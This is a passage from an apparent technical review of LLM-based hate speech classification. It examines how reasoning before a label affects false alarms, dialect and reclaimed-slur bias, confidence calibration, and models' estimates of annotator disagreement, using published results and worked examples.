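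Models can also write the context themselves, which may increase both false alarms and missed cases. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model writes background information about a post, and a classifier uses the post and the background together to label it. Adding the background led the classifier to flag 187 harmless posts (about 4.4% of the test set) that it had passed without it, and to miss 158 hateful posts that it had caught.

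In one of the new false alarms, the classifier flagged a post warning that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The background linked groypers to hateful ideologies, and the classifier treated the post as hateful too. The misses often involved openly hateful posts followed by long, neutral background, which made the combined text look more like a description than an attack. These cases show how relevant facts written before the label can lead to the wrong label, but the counts leave out the errors that the background corrected, so they don't show whether it helped overall.

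### Reclaimed slurs and minority dialects

False alarms can do the most harm to the groups that moderation is supposed to protect. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied slurs that members of the targeted group use in a friendly or proud way. They took 109 tweets by non-binary users, including one whose author wished for "another queer coworker", and replaced the slur in each with others from a list. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each version would be harmful if the author belonged to the group and if the author did not.

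The language models did worst on texts that showed signs of coming from a member of the group, where F1 was never above 0.24. The low score partly reflects how few of these texts were harmful. If 5 texts in 100 are harmful and a model flags 40, including all five harmful ones, its recall is perfect, but its precision is 0.125 and its F1 is only 0.22. That model would still flag more than a third of the harmless texts. The tweets were also deliberately difficult, because the team chose ones that an automatic toxicity detector rated as highly toxic.

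Dorn and colleagues told the models who the author was, and then also asked for chain-of-thought reasoning about it, with only limited improvement. Missing information does not explain the failure, because the text contained clues about the author and these prompts stated the author's identity explicitly. The models seem to have given the slur more weight than any opposing evidence in their reasoning.

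A model can also mistake ordinary features of a dialect for hostility if it was trained on little text in that dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when it didn't mention race. It also cites an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it.

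None of that research compares reasoning with direct labelling. Reasoning could help if the model restated a post in standard English before judging it, but it could do harm if the model misread an idiom and reasoned from the misreading. A fair test would give the model the same harmless messages in both varieties, with reasoning on and off, and compare the false positive rates. Reasoning would count as an improvement only if it narrowed the gap between the two varieties, because a higher threshold for flagging posts could reduce false alarms in both and still leave dialect speakers with more than their share.

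## Confidence and calibration

A moderation team can't prevent every error, but it can have a person check the doubtful labels if it knows which ones they are. To identify them, it needs the model's confidence in each label, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the label is right. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the model is right. On general-knowledge questions, models trained to reason state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models do, although longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in answers that stay wrong. There is almost no comparable evidence for bias labels. The most detailed study, on implicit hate speech, had models explain their labels only after giving them.

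### Three ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number along with the label, so that the model writes "yes, 80%". This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text. Another way is to run the same text several times, changing the examples in the prompt or letting the model sample different words, and count how often the runs agree. If four of five runs give "yes", the confidence is 80%. A third way is to read the probability that the model assigns to the label.

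Reasoning affects the label probability most directly. In the invented numbers for the new-hire sentence, 70% of the reasoning texts made "yes" 90% likely and the other 30% made "no" 90% likely. If the software always takes the more probable label, every run reports 90% confidence, but only 70% of the runs are right if "yes" is correct. Under direct labelling, the same model wrongly chose "no", but with only 55% confidence, which correctly indicated that the label was unreliable.

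In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared label probabilities with stated confidence. They observed that once the written reasoning has named an answer, the probabilities for the final answer are heavily biased. The same bias probably produced the extreme scores that Chegini and colleagues found in safety detectors.

Agreement across runs avoids this problem because it measures how often different reasoning texts lead to different labels. For the new-hire sentence, it would be near 70%. But it takes several times as much compute and misses errors that all the runs share. If the model reads a sarcastic post literally in all five runs, they will all agree on the wrong label. Under direct labelling, repeating the same prompt adds little, since the share of "yes" answers only estimates the label probability.

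When a model states its confidence as a number after reasoning, reasoning that raised a serious objection may lower the number, and reasoning that only added support may raise it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that solving a problem and judging confidence also interfere with each other when the model does both in one pass, an effect it calls "reasoning contamination." According to this study, a model's internal activity contains a good signal of whether its answer is right, but the number it writes is based on a different, nearly unrelated signal. The study proposes asking for the confidence in a separate pass.

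### Three measures of calibration

Suppose that Model A labels ten texts and states a confidence for each.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the labels into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the labels:

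ECE = Σ (labels in bin / all labels) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

For Model A this is 0.6 × |0.83 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.08. Lower is better.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Model A's five right labels at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and its one wrong label at 90% contributes 0.81. At 60%, the right labels contribute 0.16 each and the wrong ones 0.36 each. The contributions total 1.90, so the Brier score is 0.19. A lower score is again better.

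AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the safety tests, it compared unsafe texts with safe ones. Model A has seven right labels and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher confidence in 10 pairs and ties in 9, so AUROC is (10 + 4.5) / 21 = 0.69. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones.

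Suppose Model B gives the same ten labels, each with 70% confidence. It has a perfect ECE of zero because 70% of its labels are right, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which labels to check because it is the same for all of them. Its Brier score is 0.21 and its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC usually matters more than ECE for choosing posts to review. If labels stated at 95% are right 80% of the time, a team can treat 95% as 80%. This correction lowers the ECE but leaves the labels in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but it also improves when a model becomes more accurate, so a team needs to read it alongside accuracy.

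### Five prompts for implicit hate speech

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now old. They drew 1,200 texts each from Latent Hatred and the Social Bias Frames posts, and 260 from the machine-generated ToxiGen. They removed texts with profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. Each prompt contained six labelled examples and asked for the verdict in one of five ways: a plain yes or no, a choice between A and B, a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral", a yes or no with a step-by-step explanation, or a yes or no with the target named.

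The paper calls the explanation prompt "chain of thought", but the prompt's instruction is to answer yes or no and "then give your explanation step by step", and its format also puts the explanation after the label. The target prompt similarly puts the target after the label. So neither prompt tests reasoning before the label or structured steps, though their wording and examples can still change the labels.

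The table gives precision and recall for LLaMA-2, in per cent.

| Prompt | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 64 / 80 | 81 / 76 | 95 / 90 |
| A or B | 61 / 69 | 71 / 90 | 95 / 88 |
| Fill in the blank | 60 / 93 | 69 / 93 | 84 / 96 |
| Label, then explanation | 65 / 61 | 75 / 79 | 93 / 88 |
| Label, then target | 60 / 84 | 73 / 86 | 94 / 93 |

Only the explanation prompt kept precision and recall within about five points of each other on all three datasets, but this balance did not make LLaMA-2 more accurate. Because half the texts are hateful, the false positive rate can be calculated from the published scores as recall × (1 − precision) / precision. On Latent Hatred, LLaMA-2 flagged 61% of hateful texts and 33% of harmless ones with the explanation prompt, compared with 93% and 63% with the fill-in-the-blank prompt. Accuracy was about 64% and 65%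 respectively, so the explanation prompt mainly raised the threshold for flagging a text.

Mixtral gained more. On the Social Bias Frames posts, it flagged 70% of harmless texts with the plain question but 23% with the explanation prompt, and its accuracy rose from 64% to 82%. Naming the target after the label helped about as much. Examples with explanations or targets may have shown Mixtral more clearly what counts as hateful, or the plain question may have been a poor prompt for it. Many of the models' false alarms were neutral texts about sensitive groups and topics, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home".

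Zhang and colleagues then compared the three kinds of confidence. The scores below are for GPT-3.5, which labelled about 72% of the Latent Hatred texts and 97% of the ToxiGen texts correctly. The paper describes its ECE as averaging squared gaps, but its scores fit the ordinary version, which averages absolute gaps.

| Confidence | Latent Hatred: ECE | Latent Hatred: AUROC | ToxiGen: ECE | ToxiGen: AUROC |
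|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.054 | 0.580 | 0.144 | 0.788 |
| Agreement across runs | 0.170 | 0.575 | 0.035 | 0.704 |
| Label probability | 0.151 | 0.667 | 0.045 | 0.959 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE on the hard dataset and the worst on the easy one, and the reverse was true for agreement. Each method's confidence stayed within a narrow range whatever the difficulty. Stated confidence was mostly around 70% to 80%, near the accuracy on hard texts, and agreement was mostly above 90%, near the accuracy on easy ones. As with Model B, a method could have a good ECE without distinguishing right labels from wrong ones. Mixtral's stated confidence was an extreme case, with an AUROC of about 0.5 on all three datasets.

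The models may have stated a narrow range of confidence partly because they imitated the six examples in the prompt, which had confidences of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90% (73% on average). The result is therefore weak evidence about how models rate their confidence without such examples.

Label probability had the highest AUROC for every model on every dataset. Agreement between runs had a lower AUROC because a handful of runs can produce only a few values, such as 3/5 or 4/5. Its AUROC rose as the number of runs increased from 3 to 13 but stayed below that of label probability. The label probabilities were taken before the model wrote any explanation, so this ranking may not hold when the model reasons first.

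No prompt was consistently best for calibration. When Brier scores were computed from label probabilities, the explanation prompt had the lowest score in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the A-or-B prompt in three, and the fill-in-the-blank and target prompts in one each. Three of the explanation prompt's four best results were with Mixtral, and much of the improvement there came from higher accuracy. On the Social Bias Frames posts, Mixtral's Brier score improved from 0.204 with the plain question to 0.136 with the explanation prompt, but its ECE barely changed, from 0.094 to 0.091.

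### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

Research on general questions comes closer to testing how reasoning affects confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using two collections of factual questions and four sets of harder exam questions. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

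The study compared ordinary reasoning with "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks itself and sometimes changes direction. Both groups had instructions to reason step by step, so the study did not test reasoning against direct answers. Qwen3 with thinking on and off should have been the cleanest comparison, but the published scores for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical in every column to those of another model, QwQ. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the Qwen3 comparison is weak evidence.

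A better test removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen 32B's reasoning before asking for the answer and confidence. For the middle row below, another model cut the alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only a straight argument for the final answer.

| Reasoning supplied | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
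| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Straight argument only | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy barely differs between the first two rows, but ECE is much worse without the detours, about as bad as with no reasoning. Reasoning without detours still helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones, as its AUROC shows. The bottom row may overstate the harm of answering directly, because this model was trained to reason first. Removing the passage where the model explicitly assessed its own confidence made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from thinking about the question.

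Ordinary models did not benefit from ordinary reasoning. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they wrote anything and worse by the end. But when Yoon and colleagues gave the models three examples of slow thinking, calibration improved on both factual datasets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for instance, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. If this carries over to bias labels, "think step by step" may do little to calibrate an ordinary model's confidence, while a prompt that makes it argue for the opposite label could help. For the new-hire sentence, the model would have to consider whether the man had asked for paper before it stated its confidence.

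Michael and colleagues also found that reasoning models were better calibrated on questions whose true probabilities are known. Their LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the true probability. The average correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. Both groups' guesses were about equally good, so better answers don't explain the gap.

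The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence better to difficulty. Across all the models, average stated confidence was 34% for guesses that had to be right within one year, when the actual probability was about 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, when it was 92%. This overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is also common in people, but it was much weaker in the reasoning models. However, the reasoning models differed from the ordinary models in other ways and were often stronger, and the ordinary models again had a prompt to reason step by step. The result is therefore better evidence for training a model to reason than for asking an ordinary model for reasons.

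### Evidence that longer reasoning causes overconfidence

The opposing evidence comes mostly from studies that vary how long a single model reasons. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. They then compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They conclude in the abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average.

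The effect depended on whether reasoning produced better answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE increased by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the increase means that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. However, these questions exclude every one that longer reasoning corrected.

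*Don't Think Twice!* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess how much confidence experts had assigned to statements from climate reports, from low to very high. As the model's thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its guesses went from 6% too high to 21.3% too high. A similar rise occurred with judgements about what causes cancer. The paper is often a natural citation for the claim that thinking longer harms calibration, but these guesses were the model's answers, and it never stated how sure it was of them. The upward drift resembles a threshold shift more than a change in self-assessment.

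Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that confidence can rise faster than accuracy as reasoning gets longer, because a model commits to an early guess and then accumulates support for it. But in their experiment, accuracy rose faster. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning. Between no reasoning and the heaviest reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence, calculated from the published gaps between confidence and accuracy, rose only from about 95% to 98%. The model remained badly overconfident, but the gap roughly halved.

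The study's ECE scores can't settle the matter either. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet the paper reports an ECE of 0.015 and a gap of 0.245. Only 42% of responses were usable, and a model that hedged instead of giving a number would have dropped out of the results.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon et al. and Michael et al. compared models trained to reason with ordinary ones, while Mei et al. compared more reasoning with less in models that already reasoned. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still gain nothing from reasoning longer. When Yoon et al. forced models to keep thinking by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve.

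The effect on calibration depends on the task, because longer reasoning often raises confidence whether or not it finds a better answer. On the trick questions, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so overconfidence shrank. The same rise in confidence would have made overconfidence worse if accuracy hadn't changed. But accuracy can't fully explain the effect, because full reasoning improved calibration on TriviaQA without making the answers more accurate than a straight argument did. What the model writes evidently matters too, particularly whether it seriously considers alternatives.

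How confidence is measured probably explains another part. Nearly all the favourable results use confidence stated by the model, whereas Chegini and colleagues found the sharp loss of recall in QwQ only when they used label probabilities. A model can state a number that expresses some doubt even when its reasoning has made the next word almost certain.

These findings suggest that reasoning could improve calibration on veiled remarks if it makes the bias labels more accurate or brings out an innocent reading. It could also make a model more confident in its mistakes when the model lacks the context to interpret a post, as in the SimpleQA results. Which effect is larger on a real platform is an open question.

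### Newer models on hate speech

Recent studies of hate speech measure confidence, but they don't compare reasoning with direct labelling. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) had models classify hate speech while adopting political personas. Models with ordinary safety training reached 69.0% accuracy, and "uncensored" models with little of it reached 64.1%. The study found that models were overconfident throughout, so much so that their own certainty was unreliable.

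Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that four current models differed widely on HateCheck in how well their stated confidence separated correct labels from errors. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash, so a team could find many of these models' errors by reviewing their low-confidence labels. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash it was 0.778, and 84% of the model's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, so a team that reviewed only labels below 0.9 would miss them.

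The classifiers' confidence also did not reveal their bias between target groups. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. It labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The models' average confidence in their errors did not differ systematically between target groups, so sending low-confidence labels to reviewers would not close this gap. To find the bias, reviewers would have to swap the group in the sentence and compare the labels.

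Wang and Song left each model's reasoning at its default setting, and their prompt asked for a label, a confidence and a rationale. Some models may have reasoned at length before answering and others hardly at all, which could explain part of the difference between them. HateCheck's sentences have fairly clear answers, so confidence may be less informative on ordinary posts.

A proper test would run one model on the same posts with thinking on and off, record all three kinds of confidence, and report accuracy, Brier score and AUROC for each. No study of bias labels discussed so far has done this. Chegini and colleagues came closest, but they studied unsafe content in general.

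Such a test also needs a realistic standard for how confident a model should be. When people disagree about a text, even the best possible label will often differ from the answer key, so a model that reports 95% confidence after reasoning is overconfident, however good its argument. The test would also have to be large, because each confidence bin needs several hundred labels to distinguish a small change in calibration from noise.

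## Texts on which people disagree

A model can correctly predict how most people would label a text and still estimate wrongly how many would disagree. Calibration scores don't measure this, because they compare the model's confidence with a single correct label. A moderation team could use estimates of disagreement to decide which posts need several human readers. In the main study of the subject, ordinary models usually estimated the human split more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first, while reasoning models did worse on the most divided texts. For hate speech, neither kind of reasoning clearly made models better at identifying posts that divide people.

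### Confidence and a 60/40 split

If 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful, the majority label is "hateful". A model that gives this label with 100% confidence is right, and its calibration error on the post is zero. But anyone who reads that confidence as the share of people who would call the post hateful overestimates that share by 40 points.

The right level of confidence also depends on how many annotators produce the answer key. If 60% of people find a post hateful, the majority of three annotators will label it "hateful" about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 annotators will do so about 98% of the time. A well-calibrated model should therefore be 65% confident with three annotators and 98% confident with 101, although the share of people who find the post hateful is the same. So even if reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary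 ones, they may be no better at telling how divided people are.

### How much annotators disagree

Careful annotators often disagree about bias. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Carelessness explains little of this, because every annotator correctly judged at least 95% of the 450 clear cases that the researchers hid among the comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55%, so people, like models, seem to have different decision thresholds.

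The level of disagreement in a dataset also depends on its categories and annotators, not only on its texts. In HateXplain, three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of the disagreement is between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the 33% expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. Agreement on HateXplain's labels, corrected for chance, is 0.42, according to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026). It is 0.75 for a set of Brazilian comments that two experts labelled only as offensive or not.

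Small panels also hide disagreement. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, three annotators will all give the same label with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, so more than a quarter of such posts will look undisputed. Spread is usually measured by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who say "hateful". The variance is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. With n annotators, the observed variance is on average (1 − 1/n) times the true variance, so if the true variance is 0.24, three annotators will show 0.16 on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same kind of bias in entropy, another measure of spread. Even a model that knew the true split for every text would therefore get an imperfect score.

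### Measuring a predicted split

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of annotators would give a text a certain label. They used posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, comments labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and people's preferences between chatbot replies. To reduce the effect of stray errors, they kept only items with at least four annotators.

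They tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, in three settings: an ordinary model that stated the share at once, the same model reasoning first, and a reasoning model built on the same base model. For example, they compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree. Half the tests also included five examples, each with the split in people's answers.

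The study has two main measures. Write p for the human share and p̂ for the model's estimate.

- *Variance correlation* is the correlation, across texts, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂). It is high if the model expects more disagreement on the texts that do divide people.
- *Distance* is the average of |p − p̂|, so lower is better.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in this invented example.

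| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Variance correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 40% | 100% | – | – |
| Model C | 30% | 50% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Model D | 10% | 0% | 100% | −0.5 | 0.17 |

Model D is closer to the human shares on average, but it predicts full agreement on the only text that people disagree on. Model C overestimates disagreement on every text, but a team that reviewed the text it was most uncertain about would find the one that people disagree on.

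Ni and colleagues measured both on 1,000 random items from each dataset. They also measured distance on 200 divided items, where at least two annotators, making up between a third and a half of the panel, disagreed with the majority.

### The effect of reasoning on predicted splits

When ordinary models reasoned before classifying, they came closer to the human shares in 72% of 50 comparisons on random items and in 70% on items that divided people. On the divided items, reasoning models came closer than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely made a significant difference.

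The scores for individual models reproduce the 18% only if a reasoning model counts as winning when it beats the ordinary model both with and without reasoning. If the three settings were equally good, each would win about a third of the time. Compared with direct answers alone, the reasoning models came closer to people in about half of the comparisons. The result therefore shows that an ordinary model that reasons first usually does better than a reasoning model on texts on which people disagree, but not that an ordinary model answering directly does.

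The table gives the average results for hate speech.

| Measure | Examples in prompt | Direct | Reasoning first | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random posts | No | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.374 |
| | Yes | 0.355 | 0.380 | 0.416 |
| Distance, random posts | No | 0.229 | 0.203 | 0.177 |
| | Yes | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
| Distance, divided posts | No | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
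| | Yes | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.232 |

The figures for divided posts without examples are averages of the individual models' scores, because the study's summary table appears to swap the results for hate speech and chatbot preferences.

Reasoning models were closest to people on random posts, most of which cause little disagreement. Ordinary models that reasoned first were closest on divided posts, but a program that always answered "50%" would have been closer still. The human share on divided posts is always within a sixth of one half, so the program's distance could not exceed 0.167, while the best model scored 0.180. A model can therefore do well on this test by giving middling answers to everything, without knowing which posts are contested. Reasoning models may have done worse on divided posts partly because they gave fewer middling answers. But middling answers don't fully explain the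 gain from reasoning first, because reasoning first also reduced the distance on random posts.

Variance correlation is a better test of whether a model can find contested posts, and reasoning made little difference on this measure. The largest gap in the table, between averages of 0.355 and 0.416, comes mostly from the smallest pair of models, whose scores were 0.111 and 0.353. Without that pair, the averages are 0.417 and 0.432.

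The highest correlation, 0.461, came from Qwen2.5 32B when it answered directly. With reasoning, the highest were 0.436 for an ordinary model and 0.449 for a reasoning model. Correlations of this size have a margin of error of about 0.05 with 1,000 posts, so these differences could be due to chance. Without examples, reasoning first lowered Qwen2.5 32B's correlation to 0.398 but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.288 to 0.381. On irony, too, reasoning helped the model with the weaker direct score and hurt the other.

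### Why reasoning models may miss disagreement

Ni and colleagues read 40 hate speech cases in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, gave very different estimates. In 85% of these cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as something everyone would apply in the same way. V3's responses focused more on how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, one post claimed that technology companies were plotting to steal an election for a desperate "Left". R1 did not classify the left as a protected group, while V3's response was that people on the left might take offence.

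Ni and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn this habit from training on mathematics and code, where each question has one right answer. Annotators read the same guidelines differently. The prompt for hate speech includes offensive language that "may or may not be directed at individuals or groups". Taken literally, this covers swearing about a late train, but many annotators would not call that hate speech.

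The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because each reasoning model differs from its ordinary counterpart in training as well as in how much it reasons. Ni and colleagues point out that reasoning itself is probably not to blame, since ordinary models improved when they reasoned first. However, the prompt for those models included an instruction to focus their reasoning on how clear or ambiguous the post was. The output formats in the other two settings had no such instruction, so part of the improvement may come from that wording.

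Considering different readers also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Ordinary models tended to give higher hate scores to posts with capital letters or exclamation marks. For "DEFEND EUROPA", which no annotator called hateful, an ordinary model that reasoned first predicted 60% and a reasoning model predicted 30%.

A better test of the explanation would be to apply reinforcement learning to one model and measure its estimates before and after. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for offensive language, sarcasm and sentiment in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They fine-tuned models to give a label, a rationale and a confidence that matches the share of annotators who agree with the label. In one version, they then rewarded the model only for matching the majority label. In their full method, they also gave more weight to disagreement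 during fine-tuning and then rewarded the model for explaining and matching the human split. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B on offensive language, where the correlation is between the human and predicted shares, not their variances.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | Distance | Correlation of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.577 |
| Fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.671 |
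| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for correct labels | 81.9% | 0.168 | 0.713 |
| Full method | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.749 |

Rewarding only correct labels did not make the model worse at predicting disagreement about offence, though it lowered the correlation on sentiment from 0.736 to 0.714. So training towards a single answer does not always remove a model's ability to predict disagreement. But this training was short and used the task itself, whereas reasoning models are trained at length on problems with checkable answers. The results are also limited evidence about reasoning before the label, because the model gives its label first and its rationale afterwards.

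### Stating a proportion or sampling labels

A researcher can ask a model to state a proportion, or ask it for one label many times and count the answers. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods, using ten samples per text. Stated proportions gave a higher variance correlation in 95% of 120 comparisons and a lower distance on divided items in 98%. Sampling predicted the majority label better in about 72%.

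The methods give different results because they measure different things. The sampling prompt requested the label that most annotators would choose. If 60% of annotators would label a text "hateful", a model with an accurate estimate of that split should answer "hateful" all ten times, which the count would record as 100%. The count therefore measures the model's confidence about which label the majority would choose rather than the size of that majority.

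Sampling is at a disadvantage on divided texts. If all ten samples give the majority label, their share differs from the human share by 0.33 to 0.5, and if they all give the minority label, it differs by 0.5 to 0.67. On divided hate speech posts, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.478 with sampling and 0.262 when it stated the share directly. Reasoning before each sample lowered the sampling score only to 0.430, perhaps because different reasoning texts sometimes led to different labels.

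Asking for the model's own opinion might not solve the problem. Repeated answers come from one model, and training models to follow instructions tends to make them more confident. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) suggests that this limits how much answers vary between runs, which may explain why some models fail to reproduce human disagreement.

Stating proportions also works better for opinion surveys. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's answers to questions about health and science, American politics, and moral values. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, five models averaged 80.1 when they stated the distribution of answers and 64.0 when the researchers sampled five single answers.

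Sampling suits a team that needs one label per post. With sampling, reasoning first beat direct labelling at predicting the majority label in 62.5% of comparisons, and reasoning models beat ordinary ones equally often. Asking the model to state a proportion suits a team that wants to find contested posts, and a team that needs both can run two prompts.

### Narrower scores from model judges

A model's uncertainty also shows in its label probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score chatbot replies from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a short explanation. The researchers then used either the most probable score or the average of all nine scores, weighted by probability.

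The average score keeps information that the most probable score loses. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.9. If the judge writes an explanation that makes 7 almost certain for both replies, the averages are nearly equal too.

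Reasoning narrowed the scores. On one benchmark, it reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single replies from 0.103 to 0.039, with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1. When the researchers used averages, direct scoring was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. On the benchmark above, direct scoring raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on single replies from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

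Reasoning mostly helped when the judge only had to name the better of two replies. Llama 3.1 8B was right 74.2% of the time with reasoning and 68.6% without it, but GPT-4o did slightly better without it on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues think smaller models need the reasoning to make use of both replies at once. For bias labels, this suggests direct scoring may be better for rating how hostile a single post is, while reasoning may help a small model decide which of two posts is worse.

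The narrower spread may be due as much to the method as to the judge, because each score came after only one explanation. Averaging scores over several explanations might restore some of the spread, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Even without reasoning, the spread of GPT-4o's scores correlated only weakly with the spread of human judgments. On 961 comparisons with several human judges, the correlation was 0.24 to 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 to 0.21 with it. Reasoning therefore removed little useful information about which comparisons people disagree on.

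### Reasoning about social groups

A model can also predict how a particular group would judge a text, such as how women would judge a sexist joke. Another risk here is that the model's reasoning may rely on a generalisation about the group. Kambhatla and colleagues noticed this when they named a group in the prompt and asked Claude 3.5 to reason first. In one case, its reasoning included the claim that men generally report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, and the answers it then predicted were more skewed than the real ones.

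When the prompt named a group, reasoning lowered Claude's match with people from 89.0 to 79.7 on the health and science survey and from 91.9 to 80.3 on the American politics survey, but raised it from 75.6 to 79.7 on the moral values survey. OLMo 2 7B, a much smaller model, improved with reasoning by 12 and 14 points on the first two surveys and barely changed on the third. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that more capable models overthink such questions.

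Their other results cast doubt on that explanation. When they gave Claude five examples instead of asking for reasoning, its scores on health and science and on American politics fell slightly further, to 78.9 and 79.7. Something else that changed in both prompts may have caused much of the loss. The answer about men and women still shows how reasoning can turn a modest difference between groups into a stereotype. A model asked about the sexist joke could similarly reason that women are more sensitive to sexism and predict that nearly all of them would be offended, when women are divided.

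### Learning from individual annotators

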